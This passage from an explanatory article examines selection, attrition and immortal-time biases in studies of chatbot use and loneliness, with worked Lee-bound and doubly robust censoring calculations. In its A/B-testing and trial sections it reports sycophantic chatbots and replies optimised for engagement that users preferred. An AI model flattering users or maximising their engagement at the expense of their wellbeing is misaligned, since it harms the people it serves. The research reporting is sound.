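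Greater social chatbot use predicted more isolation later, and greater isolation predicted more use later. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that the broader measure reflects a more stable self-image, which she would not expect chatbots to change. Her explanation is plausible, but Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution, and the isolation result is based on a single question.

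The survey also lost many participants. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), 2,149 people answered at least once, but only 979 answered all four times and 466 answered three times. The remaining 704, about a third, answered once or twice. People who answered only once give no information about change. Those whose loneliness was rising fastest may also have been the most likely to stop answering.

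*Living with AI Companions* (2026) distinguishes people who gave up chatbots from people who left the study. Its researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and contacted them again after about a year. Of the 439 who answered, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The researchers kept these 108 in the analysis and recorded their use as zero. They found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, and the results were consistent when they analysed only the 331 who still used chatbots.

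This is reassuring about the quitters who answered, but 743 people did not answer. The researchers adjusted for this with a Heckman correction, which models response and the outcome together and allows the same unmeasured trait to influence both. The correction depends on assumptions about how that trait is distributed, and it is much more reliable if the researchers have measured something that affects whether people respond but doesn't affect their wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues used the same correction because only 237 of their participants donated chat histories. It can adjust for who donated, but it can't account for people who had left Character.AI before the survey.

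### How selecting people who stayed distorts a comparison

Suppose that 2,000 people sign up for a chatbot, half for companionship and half for entertainment. Half of each group are lonely, and the chatbot doesn't change how lonely anyone is. Lonely people who came for companionship mostly stay, because they have few alternatives, while companionship users who aren't lonely mostly drift away. People who came for entertainment leave when they get bored, whether they are lonely or not. After a month, the numbers are:

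| | Lonely at sign-up | Not lonely at sign-up | Lonely and still there | Not lonely and still there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | 500 | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Entertainment | 500 | 500 | 250 | 250 |

A researcher who surveys people with more than a month's use will find that 80% of the companionship users are lonely, compared with 50% of the entertainment users. The two groups were equally lonely at sign-up, so there was no confounding to begin with. The 30-point gap arises entirely because users' purpose and loneliness together determine who stays, and the researcher surveys only those who stayed.

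A larger survey would only estimate the same wrong value more precisely. Adjusting for age or gender would help only if those traits explained who left. The dropout rates don't reveal the problem here, because each group lost exactly half its members. Zhang and colleagues' one-month rule could have produced a gap in this way, but its size is unknown because nobody surveyed the people who left in the first month.

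The same kind of selection can hide real harm, because people whom a chatbot makes lonely may quit before the survey. A survey of the general population still includes them, but if it classifies people by current use, they count as non-users. They then raise the average loneliness of the comparison group, which can make companionship use look protective. This might contribute to a result like the one from Guangzhou, although companionship may have helped the older adults there.

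Surveys of current users also over-represent people who stay a long time. If 100 people join a platform each month, and half stay for one month and half for a year, the platform will eventually have 650 users at any moment. Of these, 600 (92%) will be people who stay for a year, although they make up only half of those who join. Zhang and colleagues suggest that comparing short-term with long-term users would give stronger causal evidence. But long-term users are the ones who chose not to leave, so this comparison has the same problem unless researchers follow both groups from the day they joined.

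### Counting use that happens later

Researchers can also get a wrong estimate by using information from after the start of follow-up to assign people to groups. Suppose that everyone who signs up sends ten messages a day for as long as they stay, and that half leave after 10 days and half after 90. An analyst calls anyone who sent at least 300 messages a heavy user and everyone else a light user. Every heavy user stayed for 90 days and every light user for 10, so heavy use appears to add 80 days. But the heavy users sent more messages only because they stayed longer.

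Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. Nobody could send 300 messages in fewer than 30 days, so defining heavy users by that total guarantees that none of them leaves in the first month. If the analyst counts only messages from the first week, everyone has sent 70 and the false difference disappears.

OpenAI's 14-day rule also uses later information, since nobody could know on the day a user entered the group whether she would reach 14 days. Yuan and colleagues relied on later information too when they identified Replika users by the phrase "my Replika". Someone who first commented in a Replika forum in January and wrote the phrase in August counts as a user from January, but only because she was still posting in August. A newcomer who lost interest after one comment would not qualify. The researchers set no such condition for people in the voice-assistant forums, so the Replika group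 may contain more people with a lasting attachment, and perhaps lasting loneliness.

For wellbeing, adding up use over the whole study can also confuse cause and effect. A break-up on day 20, for example, can make a woman lonely and raise her total use for the month, so her use may appear to have caused her loneliness. Folk and Dunn reduced this problem by relating use in one survey to loneliness in the next, although a break-up shortly before the earlier survey could still affect both answers.

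### Starting everyone at the same point

Target trial emulation, a method that Hernán and Robins helped to develop, avoids many of these mistakes. Researchers first describe the randomised trial they would run if they could, including who may join, which treatments to compare, when follow-up begins, and which outcome to measure and when. They then copy each part as closely as they can with existing data. In a trial, people qualify, receive a treatment and begin follow-up at the same time. These events must coincide in an emulation too, so that nothing that happens later affects who is in the study or which group they are in.

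This usually calls for a new-user design, which includes only people who begin the treatment during the study. For example, a chatbot company could take everyone who opens a first account in March and group them by whether they choose a companion character or a general assistant on their first day. It would adjust only for characteristics recorded by that day, not for later ones such as total messages. On day 30, it would email a loneliness questionnaire to everyone, including people who had quit. In the example of the 2,000 sign-ups, the company would find 500 lonely people in each group and correctly conclude that the chatbot had no effect.

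Some people won't answer the email, but the company knows who they are and what they were like at the start, so it can use inverse probability of censoring weighting (IPCW) to give more weight to similar people who do answer. Researchers who survey only current users have no list of the people who left, so they can't calculate these weights.

Heavy use is harder to study than a choice of character, because nobody is a heavy user on the first day. The company could classify people by their first week of use and begin follow-up on day 8, but the result would apply only to people who were still using the chatbot then. Or it could enter each new user twice, once as a heavy user and once as a light user, censor each copy when the person's behaviour no longer fits its group, and weight the remaining copies to make up for the censored ones. This keeps early quitters in the study, but it works only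 if the company has measured why people change how much they use the chatbot.

A new-user design doesn't remove confounding, since someone may choose a companion character because she has just lost a friend. A well-chosen comparison group can help. Yuan and colleagues' voice-assistant users share the companion users' interest in talking to machines, but people who ask a speaker to play music probably weren't looking for company. A new-user design also leaves out people who have already used chatbots for years, so studying long-term effects requires a long follow-up.

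The Reddit study has several parts of such an emulation, including a start date for each person, a year of earlier data and two comparison groups. Yuan and colleagues could come closer to one by selecting Replika users only on what they had written by their start date, and by treating people who stop posting as censored. The true start of use would be harder to find, because someone's first post in a Replika forum may come long after they began using the chatbot. One post that Yuan and colleagues paraphrase describes a companion the writer had already had for a year.

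## What the randomised trials measured and whom they lost

Random assignment creates groups that differ only by chance at the start of a trial. They stay comparable only if the researchers measure everyone at the end or each group loses the same kinds of people. In six recent trials, people used a chatbot, or gave one up, for two to four weeks. The reported losses ranged from about a tenth of the participants to three fifths. In the one trial that took AI away from existing users, one group lost nearly twice as large a share of its members as the other.

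### Four weeks of assigned conversations

Participant losses were heaviest in the 28-day trial that MIT and OpenAI ran alongside OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT conversations. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's own choice). Participants reported their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it. They earned $100 for completing the whole study.

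Fang and colleagues analysed 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, or 39%. Some of the others presumably lost interest, but the researchers also excluded people who missed the daily task three days in a row, sent fewer than ten messages per session on average, took more than 72 hours to return a survey, or didn't stick to their assigned version. Because this happened after random assignment, the version of the chatbot could influence who was excluded.

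Two of the rules may well have affected the groups differently. The researchers had disabled voice for the text group, but people in the voice groups could still type, so mainly the voice groups could lose members for using the wrong version. The ten-message rule may have removed more people from the text group, because people may pack several questions into one typed message but ask them one at a time when they speak.

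Suppose a chatbot has no effect on loneliness. A trial assigns 200 people to use it by text and another 200 by voice, and everyone starts with a loneliness score of 50. In each group, half have a bad month and finish at 60, and half have a good month and finish at 40. Half of the voice users having a bad month don't feel like talking aloud and type instead, so the researchers exclude them. The text group averages 50 at the end, but the voice group now has 50 people at 60 and 100 at 40, an average of about 47. Voice seems to have reduced loneliness by about three points, and adjusting for loneliness at the start can't correct this because everyone started at the same score.

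Fang and colleagues found that the voice groups were less lonely than the text group at the end of the trial, with coefficients of −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one. Data from the participants who finished can't show whether exclusions contributed, but even slight selection could produce differences this small.

The researchers also adjusted these comparisons for how long each person used the chatbot, which itself depended on the version. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Someone who spent six minutes a day with the engaging voice was therefore typical, but someone who spent that long with text was keener than usual. Matching people on time spent compares these different kinds of people, so random assignment no longer makes the groups comparable. Without the adjustment, the comparison would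 estimate the effect of being given a voice chatbot, including the effect of any extra use it prompts.

Fang and colleagues also found that participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less, and reported more dependence and compulsive use. This estimate is observational, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because participants chose for themselves whether to spend one minute a day or 27. The researchers adjusted for age, gender and each person's score at the start, but not for events during the trial, such as losing a job, that could affect both loneliness and use. Participants who socialised less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more, so some of the self-selection that confounds usage logs was present here too. To find the effect of time spent, a trial would have to randomise it, for example by setting different daily limits.

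Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that they had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. Their trial can compare voice with text, but not either one with using no chatbot.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues came closer to that comparison by taking AI away from people who already used it. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. They asked the one-day group, which served as the control, to abstain partly so that participants would be less likely to report what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, and partly to keep dropout similar in the two groups.

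During the trial, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03), a small difference. Two weeks after the trial, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.02). The 14-day group also saw more people in person, but Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood or broader psychological wellbeing.

The groups' losses had diverged by the end of the main trial. In the 14-day group, 263 of 306 people (85.9%) completed the final survey, compared with 237 of 319 (74.3%) in the one-day group. The 14-day group had the harder task but also more money at stake, which may explain why it kept a larger share of its members. Everyone could earn $22.25 for completing the surveys, but the bonus for staying off AI was $80 for the 14-day group and $5.71 for the one-day group.

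This difference could bias the result in either direction. Participants with busy social lives may skip a last survey that pays a few dollars but keep going for $80. More of them would then remain in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, making the 14-day group look less lonely even if giving up AI had no effect. If the participants who needed the larger bonus were instead lonelier than the rest, the trial would understate the benefit of giving up AI.

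Among those who finished, 214 of 263 people (81%) in the 14-day group had stayed off AI throughout, compared with 217 of 237 (92%) in the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues kept those who had used AI in their main analysis, which corresponds to the treatment-policy strategy. The −0.10 is therefore the effect of assigning people to give up AI for two weeks, and the effect of giving it up may be larger.

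To handle missing surveys, the researchers used full-information maximum likelihood, which fits one statistical model to all the surveys each person completed instead of discarding everyone with a gap. If someone answered the first three surveys and then stopped, her early answers still count and are used to estimate what her later ones would probably have been. The method assumes that scores are "missing at random", which for survey scores is the equivalent of independent censoring.

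As a robustness check, Zhao and colleagues also estimated the effect from the final survey alone, giving more weight to respondents who resembled those who had dropped out. The result was similar in size and direction. This second analysis is closer to the one they had preregistered, and its agreement with the first makes it less likely that the finding depends on the choice of model. The agreement is weaker evidence about the people who dropped out, because both methods give biased estimates if people left for reasons related to their loneliness that the earlier surveys didn't capture.

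### How far the missing people could move the result

The economist David Lee proposed another approach in 2009, in a study of how a job-training programme affected wages. Only people with jobs have wages, and the training also affected who had a job. Lee's method gives a range for the effect without assuming that the missing people resemble those who remain.

For the deactivation trial, the first step is to sort participants by whether they would complete the final survey in each group. Some would complete it in either group, some only in the 14-day group, perhaps because of the $80, and some in neither. Lee's method assumes that nobody would complete it only in the one-day group. This assumption, called monotonicity, means that being in the 14-day group can make people stay but never makes them leave.

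If that is right, everyone who finished in the one-day group would have finished in either. They make up 74.3% of that group. Random assignment means that about 74.3% of the 14-day group are people of the same kind, but 85.9% of it finished. The share of its finishers who stayed only because of their assignment is therefore

(0.8595 − 0.7429) / 0.8595 ≈ 0.136

or 13.6%, which is about 36 of the 263 people. They have no counterparts in the one-day group, so a fair comparison would leave them out. Nobody knows which 36 they are. Lee's solution is to calculate the effect twice, first removing the 36 loneliest people from the 14-day group and then the 36 least lonely. The true effect must lie between the two results, apart from sampling error.

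If the scores follow a normal distribution, the calculation needs only the share removed, q. Removing that share from one end moves the average of the rest by

φ(z) / (1 − q)

standard deviations, where z is the point on the standard normal curve with a share q beyond it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there. With q = 0.136, z is 1.10 and the shift is 0.218 / 0.864 ≈ 0.25. If the extra 36 people were the loneliest, the effect of giving up AI changes from −0.10 to −0.35. If they were the least lonely, it becomes +0.15, and giving up AI made people lonelier.

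The range of −0.35 to +0.15 is illustrative, because the −0.10 is an average over several surveys while the losses are from the last one, and real loneliness scores aren't exactly normal. Someone with the data could calculate the range directly by removing actual participants. The result would apply only to people who would finish the trial whichever group they were assigned to (a principal-stratum effect).

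The ends of the range are extreme cases, because they require the extra 36 people to be exactly the loneliest or the least lonely in their group. These people are 13.6% of the finishers, so to account for the whole result they would need to be, on average, 0.10 / 0.136 ≈ 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than the others. That is a large gap between people who differ only in how much money it takes to keep them in a study, so the losses probably don't explain the entire effect. But a gap of about 0.1 standard deviations would raise the p-value above the conventional 0.05.

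Scores from the start of the trial can narrow the range. An analyst can group people by how lonely they were at the start and remove the loneliest or least lonely finishers within each group. People who started at the same level tend to finish at similar levels, so it makes less difference who is removed. If starting and final scores have a correlation of r, and the gap in completion is the same at every starting level, the shift shrinks to

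0.25 × √(1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.8, the shift is 0.15 and the range is −0.25 to +0.05. The range would exclude zero only if the correlation were above about 0.92, which would be very high for a questionnaire that people answer twice, weeks apart.

The monotonicity assumption is plausible for most participants, given the $80, but probably not for all. Someone with a deadline in the second week might drop out to use ChatGPT, although she would have finished if she had to give it up for only a day. If many people are like her, the range is no longer guaranteed to contain the true effect.

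The assumption behind Lee's method matters even more when two groups lose equal shares of their participants, because the method then removes nobody and gives a single number, as if the losses were harmless. Fang and colleagues divided 2,539 participants evenly among conditions of about 282 people each. By the end, the conditions had 109 people on average, and the smallest had 99. If the text and voice groups lost equal shares, the method would correct nothing, even though the voice groups may have lost people who dislike talking aloud and the text group people who write few but long messages. Researchers can look for this by comparing the first-survey answers of the people who left each group, but that won't reveal differences that arose later.

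### Companions, strangers and flattery

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or, in a group without a chatbot, to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or in social health, a measure of how people feel about their relationships and community. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week and after two, but this difference was gone by the end.

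To keep people in the trial, Guingrich and Graziano paid $110 for completing it, added weekly bonuses of up to $10, sent reminders and checked daily screenshots. Even so, 28 people left (12 of the 90 in the Replika group and 16 of the 93 in the word-game group). As planned, the researchers analysed only the 155 who finished. With fewer than 80 people per group, the trial had a good chance of detecting only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed one the size of Zhao and colleagues' result.

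A chatbot's measured effect depends on what it is compared with. UBC's announcement *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting an unfamiliar fellow student, chatting with a supportive chatbot, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student and by about 2% in the other two groups. UBC's announcement gives no figure for dropout.

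UBC's researchers also looked at which students kept up their routine after the trial ended. Students randomly assigned a human partner were the most likely to continue, followed by those assigned the chatbot and then those assigned the journal. This retention ranking doesn't match the loneliness results, because the chatbot didn't make students any less lonely even though they were more likely to continue than those with the journal.

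Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the internal workings of an AI model to create five chatbot personalities, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of the five every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional topics or politics. 89% completed the trial. The warmer versions made no detectable difference to emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations) or to social health. But people who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

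That difference could mean that emotional conversations did harm or that political ones did some good. To investigate, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people in a second trial, in which 1,506 people had a single conversation and 87% returned to complete the study a month later. The people who had discussed politics for a month were doing better than this group, while those who had discussed emotional topics were doing about the same. This seems to suggest that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than did harm. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to one trial or the other, and they say the comparison is not causal. As with Fang and colleagues' result on time spent, randomisation protects only some of the comparisons within a randomised study.

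Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied chatbots that affirm whatever the user thinks. They recruited 1,400 Americans and randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. Afterwards, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although the two groups spent about as much time with other people.

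In the chatbot groups, 15.7% of participants didn't complete all 12 conversations, while 10% of the group without a chatbot left at least one of its two surveys incomplete. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in dropout between groups (χ² = 2.05, p = 0.36). Those two numbers fit a comparison of three groups, not four, so the test probably covered only the chatbot groups. If all four groups were the same size, the gap between 15.7% and 10% would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.01). The gap matters for any comparison with people who had no chatbot, although some of those who missed a conversation may still have answered the final survey. It doesn't undermine the result about sycophancy, which compares one chatbot with another.

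Four of the six trials had a comparison group with no chatbot or only a brief break from one. UBC's announcement lacks the dropout figures that Lee's calculation needs, but the calculation can be applied to the other three:

| Trial | Share completing, by group | Share of finishers to remove | Largest shift in the estimate (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days without AI 85.9%, one day 74.3% | 13.6% | 0.25 either way |
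| Ibrahim and colleagues | Chatbot 84.3%, none 90% | 6.3% | 0.13 either way |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika 86.7%, word games 82.8% | 4.5% | 0.10 either way |

In the word-game trial, completion differed by only four percentage points, but this could move the estimate by as much as the whole effect that Zhao and colleagues found. Even small differences in who stays can change the conclusion because the effects of chatbots on wellbeing in these trials are mostly 0.2 standard deviations or less.

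### Retention in platform A/B tests

A company that runs an A/B test can measure retention from its own log instead of a survey. The log covers every user the company assigned, although someone who opens a new account can be mistaken for someone who left. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes such tests on Chai, a companion platform. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would keep users talking, and used it to filter out the chatbot's less engaging ones. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. Because Chai assigned the users at random, this is good evidence that a chatbot's design can make people stay, but the tests didn't measure whether staying was good for them.

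OpenAI had a failure of this kind in April 2025, when it released an update that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic, then began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI explained the following month that it had first tried the update in an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. The measures it describes using in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, none of which would show whether a user's friendships were suffering.

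Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest why such a test could favour the wrong version. In a separate experiment, 500 people talked briefly with each of the three chatbots and then chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. A company that tested only first impressions would have picked the chatbot that left people less satisfied with their social lives in the three-week trial.

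A longer A/B test would help, but retention can still be misleading. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people initially rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, and by the twentieth conversation the gap had fallen to 4 points. Yet people who used the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. On a real platform, such people might well keep coming back, which a retention test would count as a success.

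## How the censoring-aware test works

A company that has both a usage log and an A/B test of the same feature can check the log's estimate against the trial's. To do this for every kind of user at once, an analyst gives each person in either study a number, called a signal. She constructs the signals so that their average among people with the same measured characteristics equals the difference between the two studies' conditional effects. If internal and external validity hold, that average is zero for every kind of user.

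Hussain and colleagues developed the original test for studies in which nobody drops out. Demirel and colleagues kept its overall design but replaced the signal with one that allows for censoring. Their version applies to outcomes measured as times, such as how long someone keeps using a chatbot.

### Signals when nobody drops out

The trial's half of the signal needs no model of the outcome, because the researchers know each participant's chance of treatment. Write 1{S = 0} for a number that is 1 for people in the trial and 0 for everyone else, and likewise for the treatment:

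ψ₀ = Y × 1{S = 0} / P(S = 0 | X) × ( 1{A = 1} / P(A = 1 | S = 0) − 1{A = 0} / P(A = 0 | S = 0) )

Suppose 100 people share the same characteristics, and 10 of them are in a trial that assigns half to heavy chatbot use and half to light use. The five heavy users average 53 on loneliness and the five light users average 50. The test multiplies each score by 2 because half the participants are in each arm, and by 10 because only a tenth of the 100 people are in the trial. It then gives the light users' results a minus sign. A heavy user who scores 53 therefore gets a signal of 1,060, a light user who scores 50 gets −1,000, and the 90 people in the log get zero. The average over all 100 is (5 × 1,060 − 5 × 1,000) / 100 = 3, which is the trial's estimate of the effect.

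The other half estimates the same effect from the log:

ψ₁ = 1{S = 0} / P(S = 0 | X) × ( μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) )
 + 1{S = 1} / P(S = 1 | X) × ( 1{A = 1}(Y − μ₁(X)) / P(A = 1 | X, S = 1) − 1{A = 0}(Y − μ₀(X)) / P(A = 0 | X, S = 1) )

Here μ₁(X) and μ₀(X) are the scores that a model fitted to the log predicts for heavy and light users. The top line gives each trial participant the predicted effect for someone like her. The bottom line corrects the predictions using the model's errors on people in the log. If the model predicts a gap of 5 points but the gap in the log is 8, the correction adds the missing 3. The result is right if either the predictions or the treatment probabilities are right, a property statisticians call double robustness.

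Subtracting gives each person's signal, ψ = ψ₁ − ψ₀. In the example it averages 8 − 3 = 5 among these 100 people, so the log's estimate is five points higher than the trial's. If the validity assumptions hold, then

E[ψ | X = x] = 0 for every x

Hussain and colleagues compare effects rather than the average outcome in each arm. They support this choice with ten published attempts to reproduce a trial's result from observational data. In all ten, the trial and the observational study differed less in the effect than in the event rate of at least one arm, and in six this was true of both arms.

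### Replacing the times that nobody observed

The analyst can't compute these signals from censored data because she doesn't know Y for everyone. Rubin and van der Laan (2007), in *A Doubly Robust Censoring Unbiased Transformation*, replace each person's recorded time with a substitute, ψ*. Individual substitutes can be far from the true times, but among people with the same characteristics they have the same average as Y.

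There were already two ways to do this. Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting (IPCW) uses ΔY/G(Y | X), and it works if the analyst has the right model of censoring, G. The Buckley–James method, from 1979, keeps every observed time and replaces each censored one with a prediction:

Q(X, C) = E[Y | X, Y > C]

This is the average stay among similar people who stay beyond the time at which observation stopped. It works if the analyst correctly models F(t | X), the probability that a person with characteristics X stays longer than t.

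Rubin and van der Laan's formula uses both models, and only one of them has to be right:

ψ* = ΔY / G(Y | X) + (1 − Δ) Q(X, C) / G(C | X) − ∫₀^Ỹ Q(X, c) g(c | X) / G(c | X)² dc

The term with ΔY is the IPCW value, which counts people whose departure the log recorded. The term with (1 − Δ) adds a prediction for each person who was lost. The IPCW weights already make the remaining people stand in for the lost ones, so these two terms alone would count the lost people twice. The integral removes the excess by subtracting an amount for each person at every moment when the company was still tracking her and could have lost her. In the integral, g(c | X) is the rate at which the company loses track of people with characteristics X at time c.

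The memory feature from the earlier A/B test shows how this works. Of 1,000 treated users, 500 left on day 10, the company lost track of 300 on day 20, and 200 left on day 30. The 300 would also have left on day 30, so the true average is 20 days. The right values for people in view on day 20 are Q = 30 and G = 0.4. Since all the losses fall on one day, the integral is a single amount, Q(1 − G)/G, for everyone who was still there. A lost user's ψ* then simplifies to Q, and a user who left on day 30 gets 30/G − Q(1 − G)/G. The 500 who left on day 10 keep their 10 days. The analyst might get either model wrong:

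| Predicted stay, Q | Chance of staying in view, G | ψ* if lost on day 20 | ψ* if left on day 30 | Average of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (right) | 0.4 (right) | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 40 (wrong) | 0.4 (right) | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| 30 (right) | 0.8 (wrong) | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 40 (wrong) | 0.8 (wrong) | 40 | 27.5 | 22.5 |

When G is right, the prediction adds Q for each of the 300 lost users and subtracts 1.5Q for each of the 200 others. These totals cancel whatever the value of Q, leaving the IPCW estimate. When Q is right, each user who stayed past day 20 gets a value that averages 30, whatever the value of G. If both models are wrong, the estimate may be biased.

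Rubin and van der Laan tried the three methods on records of 157 heart-transplant patients, 55 of whom had censored survival times. IPCW suggested that older patients survived slightly longer. Buckley–James suggested that survival was roughly constant up to an age between 40 and 50 and then fell. The doubly robust curve nearly matched the Buckley–James curve, which suggests that the censoring model was wrong. This was surprising because censoring resulted from the study ending and should have been unrelated to age. Rubin and van der Laan acknowledge that both models could have been wrong.

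Because it divides by G, the formula also has IPCW's problem with people who are unlikely to remain under observation. Some of the observed transplant patients had an extremely small estimated chance of remaining, and one had an estimated chance of zero. Rubin and van der Laan therefore capped survival times at five years, which kept every observed patient's estimated chance at 0.40 or higher. *Doubly robust inference with censoring unbiased transformations* (2024) extends the approach to competing risks, where one event prevents another. A chatbot company might use this to distinguish users who quit from users it banned.

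### The CDR signal

Each ψ* belongs to one arm of one study, since the analyst fits the models separately for heavy and light users in the trial and in the log. Demirel and colleagues first turn it into a signal by dividing by the probabilities of study membership and treatment:

1{S = s, A = a} ψ*ₛₐ / ( P(S = s | X) × P(A = a | X, S = s) )

This repairs the censoring in a doubly robust way, but it gives the wrong answer whenever the treatment probabilities are wrong. In a usage log those probabilities are hard to get right, because people choose for themselves. The censoring-doubly-robust (CDR) signal adds a prediction to guard against this:

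ψ^CDRₛₐ = 1{S = s} / P(S = s | X) × ( 1{A = a}(ψ*ₛₐ − μₛₐ(X)) / P(A = a | X, S = s) + μₛₐ(X) )

The prediction μₛₐ(X) is the average stay implied by the outcome-time model, calculated as the area under F. The analyst uses it for everyone in study s, including people in the other arm. For people in arm a, the analyst also adds a correction for the difference between ψ* and the prediction, with more weight if few people like them are in that arm. The factor in front makes up for the people in the other study.

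The analyst computes this for both arms of both studies and combines the four results:

ψ = ( ψ^CDR₁₁ − ψ^CDR₁₀ ) − ( ψ^CDR₀₁ − ψ^CDR₀₀ )

The first subscript is the study and the second is the arm, so the left bracket is the effect in the log and the right bracket is the effect in the trial. If censoring is independent, the average of ψ among people with characteristics x is CATE(x, 1) − CATE(x, 0).

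For this to hold, the analyst needs the right study-membership probabilities and, in each arm of each study, one of two things:

- the right outcome-time model, F; or
- the right censoring model, G, and the right treatment probabilities.

If F is right, ψ* and μ have the same average, so the correction averages zero however the analyst weights it. If G and the treatment probabilities are right, ψ* has the right average, and the μ inside the correction cancels the μ outside it, even if the prediction is poor.

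In a trial the treatment probabilities are known, so only one of the two survival models, F or G, has to be right. Which is easier to get right depends on the data. Demirel and colleagues point out that if a study loses few people, the analyst has little data for fitting G, and F may be more reliable. If observation stops only because the study ends, she can work out G from the dates on which people joined. With a log, she would need the right treatment probabilities as well as the right G, unless F is also right.

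If the study-membership probabilities are wrong, no other part of the test corrects the error. Suppose the feature adds five days to the average stay in both studies, and 10% of the people of some type are in the trial, but the analyst's model estimates 12.5%. This error multiplies the trial's effect by 0.1/0.125, giving 4 days, and the log's effect by 0.9/0.875, giving about 5.1 days. The two effects then appear to differ by more than a day, although they are identical.

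Double robustness protects only against badly fitted models. Unmeasured confounding would remain even with a perfect model of the treatment probabilities given X.

In their simulations, Demirel and colleagues fitted F and G with Cox models, which assume that each characteristic multiplies the rate of leaving, or of being lost, by a constant factor. They used logistic regression for study membership and treatment, and dropped anyone with an estimated probability below 0.05 or above 0.95. That cutoff could remove everyone from a chatbot company's data. With 1,000 people in a trial and three million in a log, a typical probability of being in the trial is about 0.0003. Without the cutoff, each participant's outcome would count about 3,000 times. The company could avoid both problems by comparing the trial with a random sample of the log, which changes the membership probabilities but not the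 effects.

### Looking for a disagreement anywhere

Testing whether the signals average zero at every x is hard because few people share exactly the same characteristics. The analyst could choose groups in advance, such as users under and over 30, and compare the two studies in each. But she would have to correct for the number of groups, and she could miss a disagreement that depends on other characteristics.

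A more general approach is to multiply each signal by a weight f(X) that depends on the person's characteristics. If the signals average zero at every x, then E[ψ f(X)] = 0 for any choice of weights. Giving everyone a weight of 1 compares the overall averages, and giving a weight of 1 to people under 30 and 0 to everyone else compares that group alone. Muandet, Jitkrittum and Kübler (2020), in *Kernel Conditional Moment Test via Maximum Moment Restriction*, showed how to check infinitely many choices together by finding the one that makes the disagreement largest:

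M² = the maximum of ( E[ψ f(X)] )² over all f of size at most 1

Statisticians call averages like E[ψ f(X)] moments, hence the name maximum moment restriction (MMR) test. The test searches over weights that are functions built from a kernel, k(x, x′), which measures how similar two people are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is 1 for people with identical characteristics and falls towards 0 as they become more different. The limit on the weights' size stops the analyst from making M² larger just by doubling them all.

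Thanks to the kernel, nobody has to carry out the search. The maximum equals

M² = E[ψ k(X, X′) ψ′]

where ψ′ and X′ belong to a second person drawn independently. The analyst estimates it by averaging over all pairs of different people:

M̂² = 1 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ ψᵢ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ψⱼ, summed over i ≠ j

If the log overstates the effect for some kind of user, people of that kind tend to have positive signals, and if it understates the effect, they tend to have negative ones. In both cases, multiplying two such people's signals together tends to give a positive product. The test adds up these products across pairs of different people. If the studies agree, the positive and negative products cancel. The sum leaves out each person's signal multiplied by itself, because that product can't be negative and would make noise look like disagreement.

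Suppose half the users want a chatbot for work and half want it for company. Compared with the trial, the log overstates the effect of a feature by two days for the work users and understates it by two days for the company users. The differences average zero, so a comparison of averages would miss them. Now take a kernel that is 1 for two people in the same group and 0 for two people in different groups. A random pair has a one-in-four chance of being two work users and a one-in-four chance of being two company users, so

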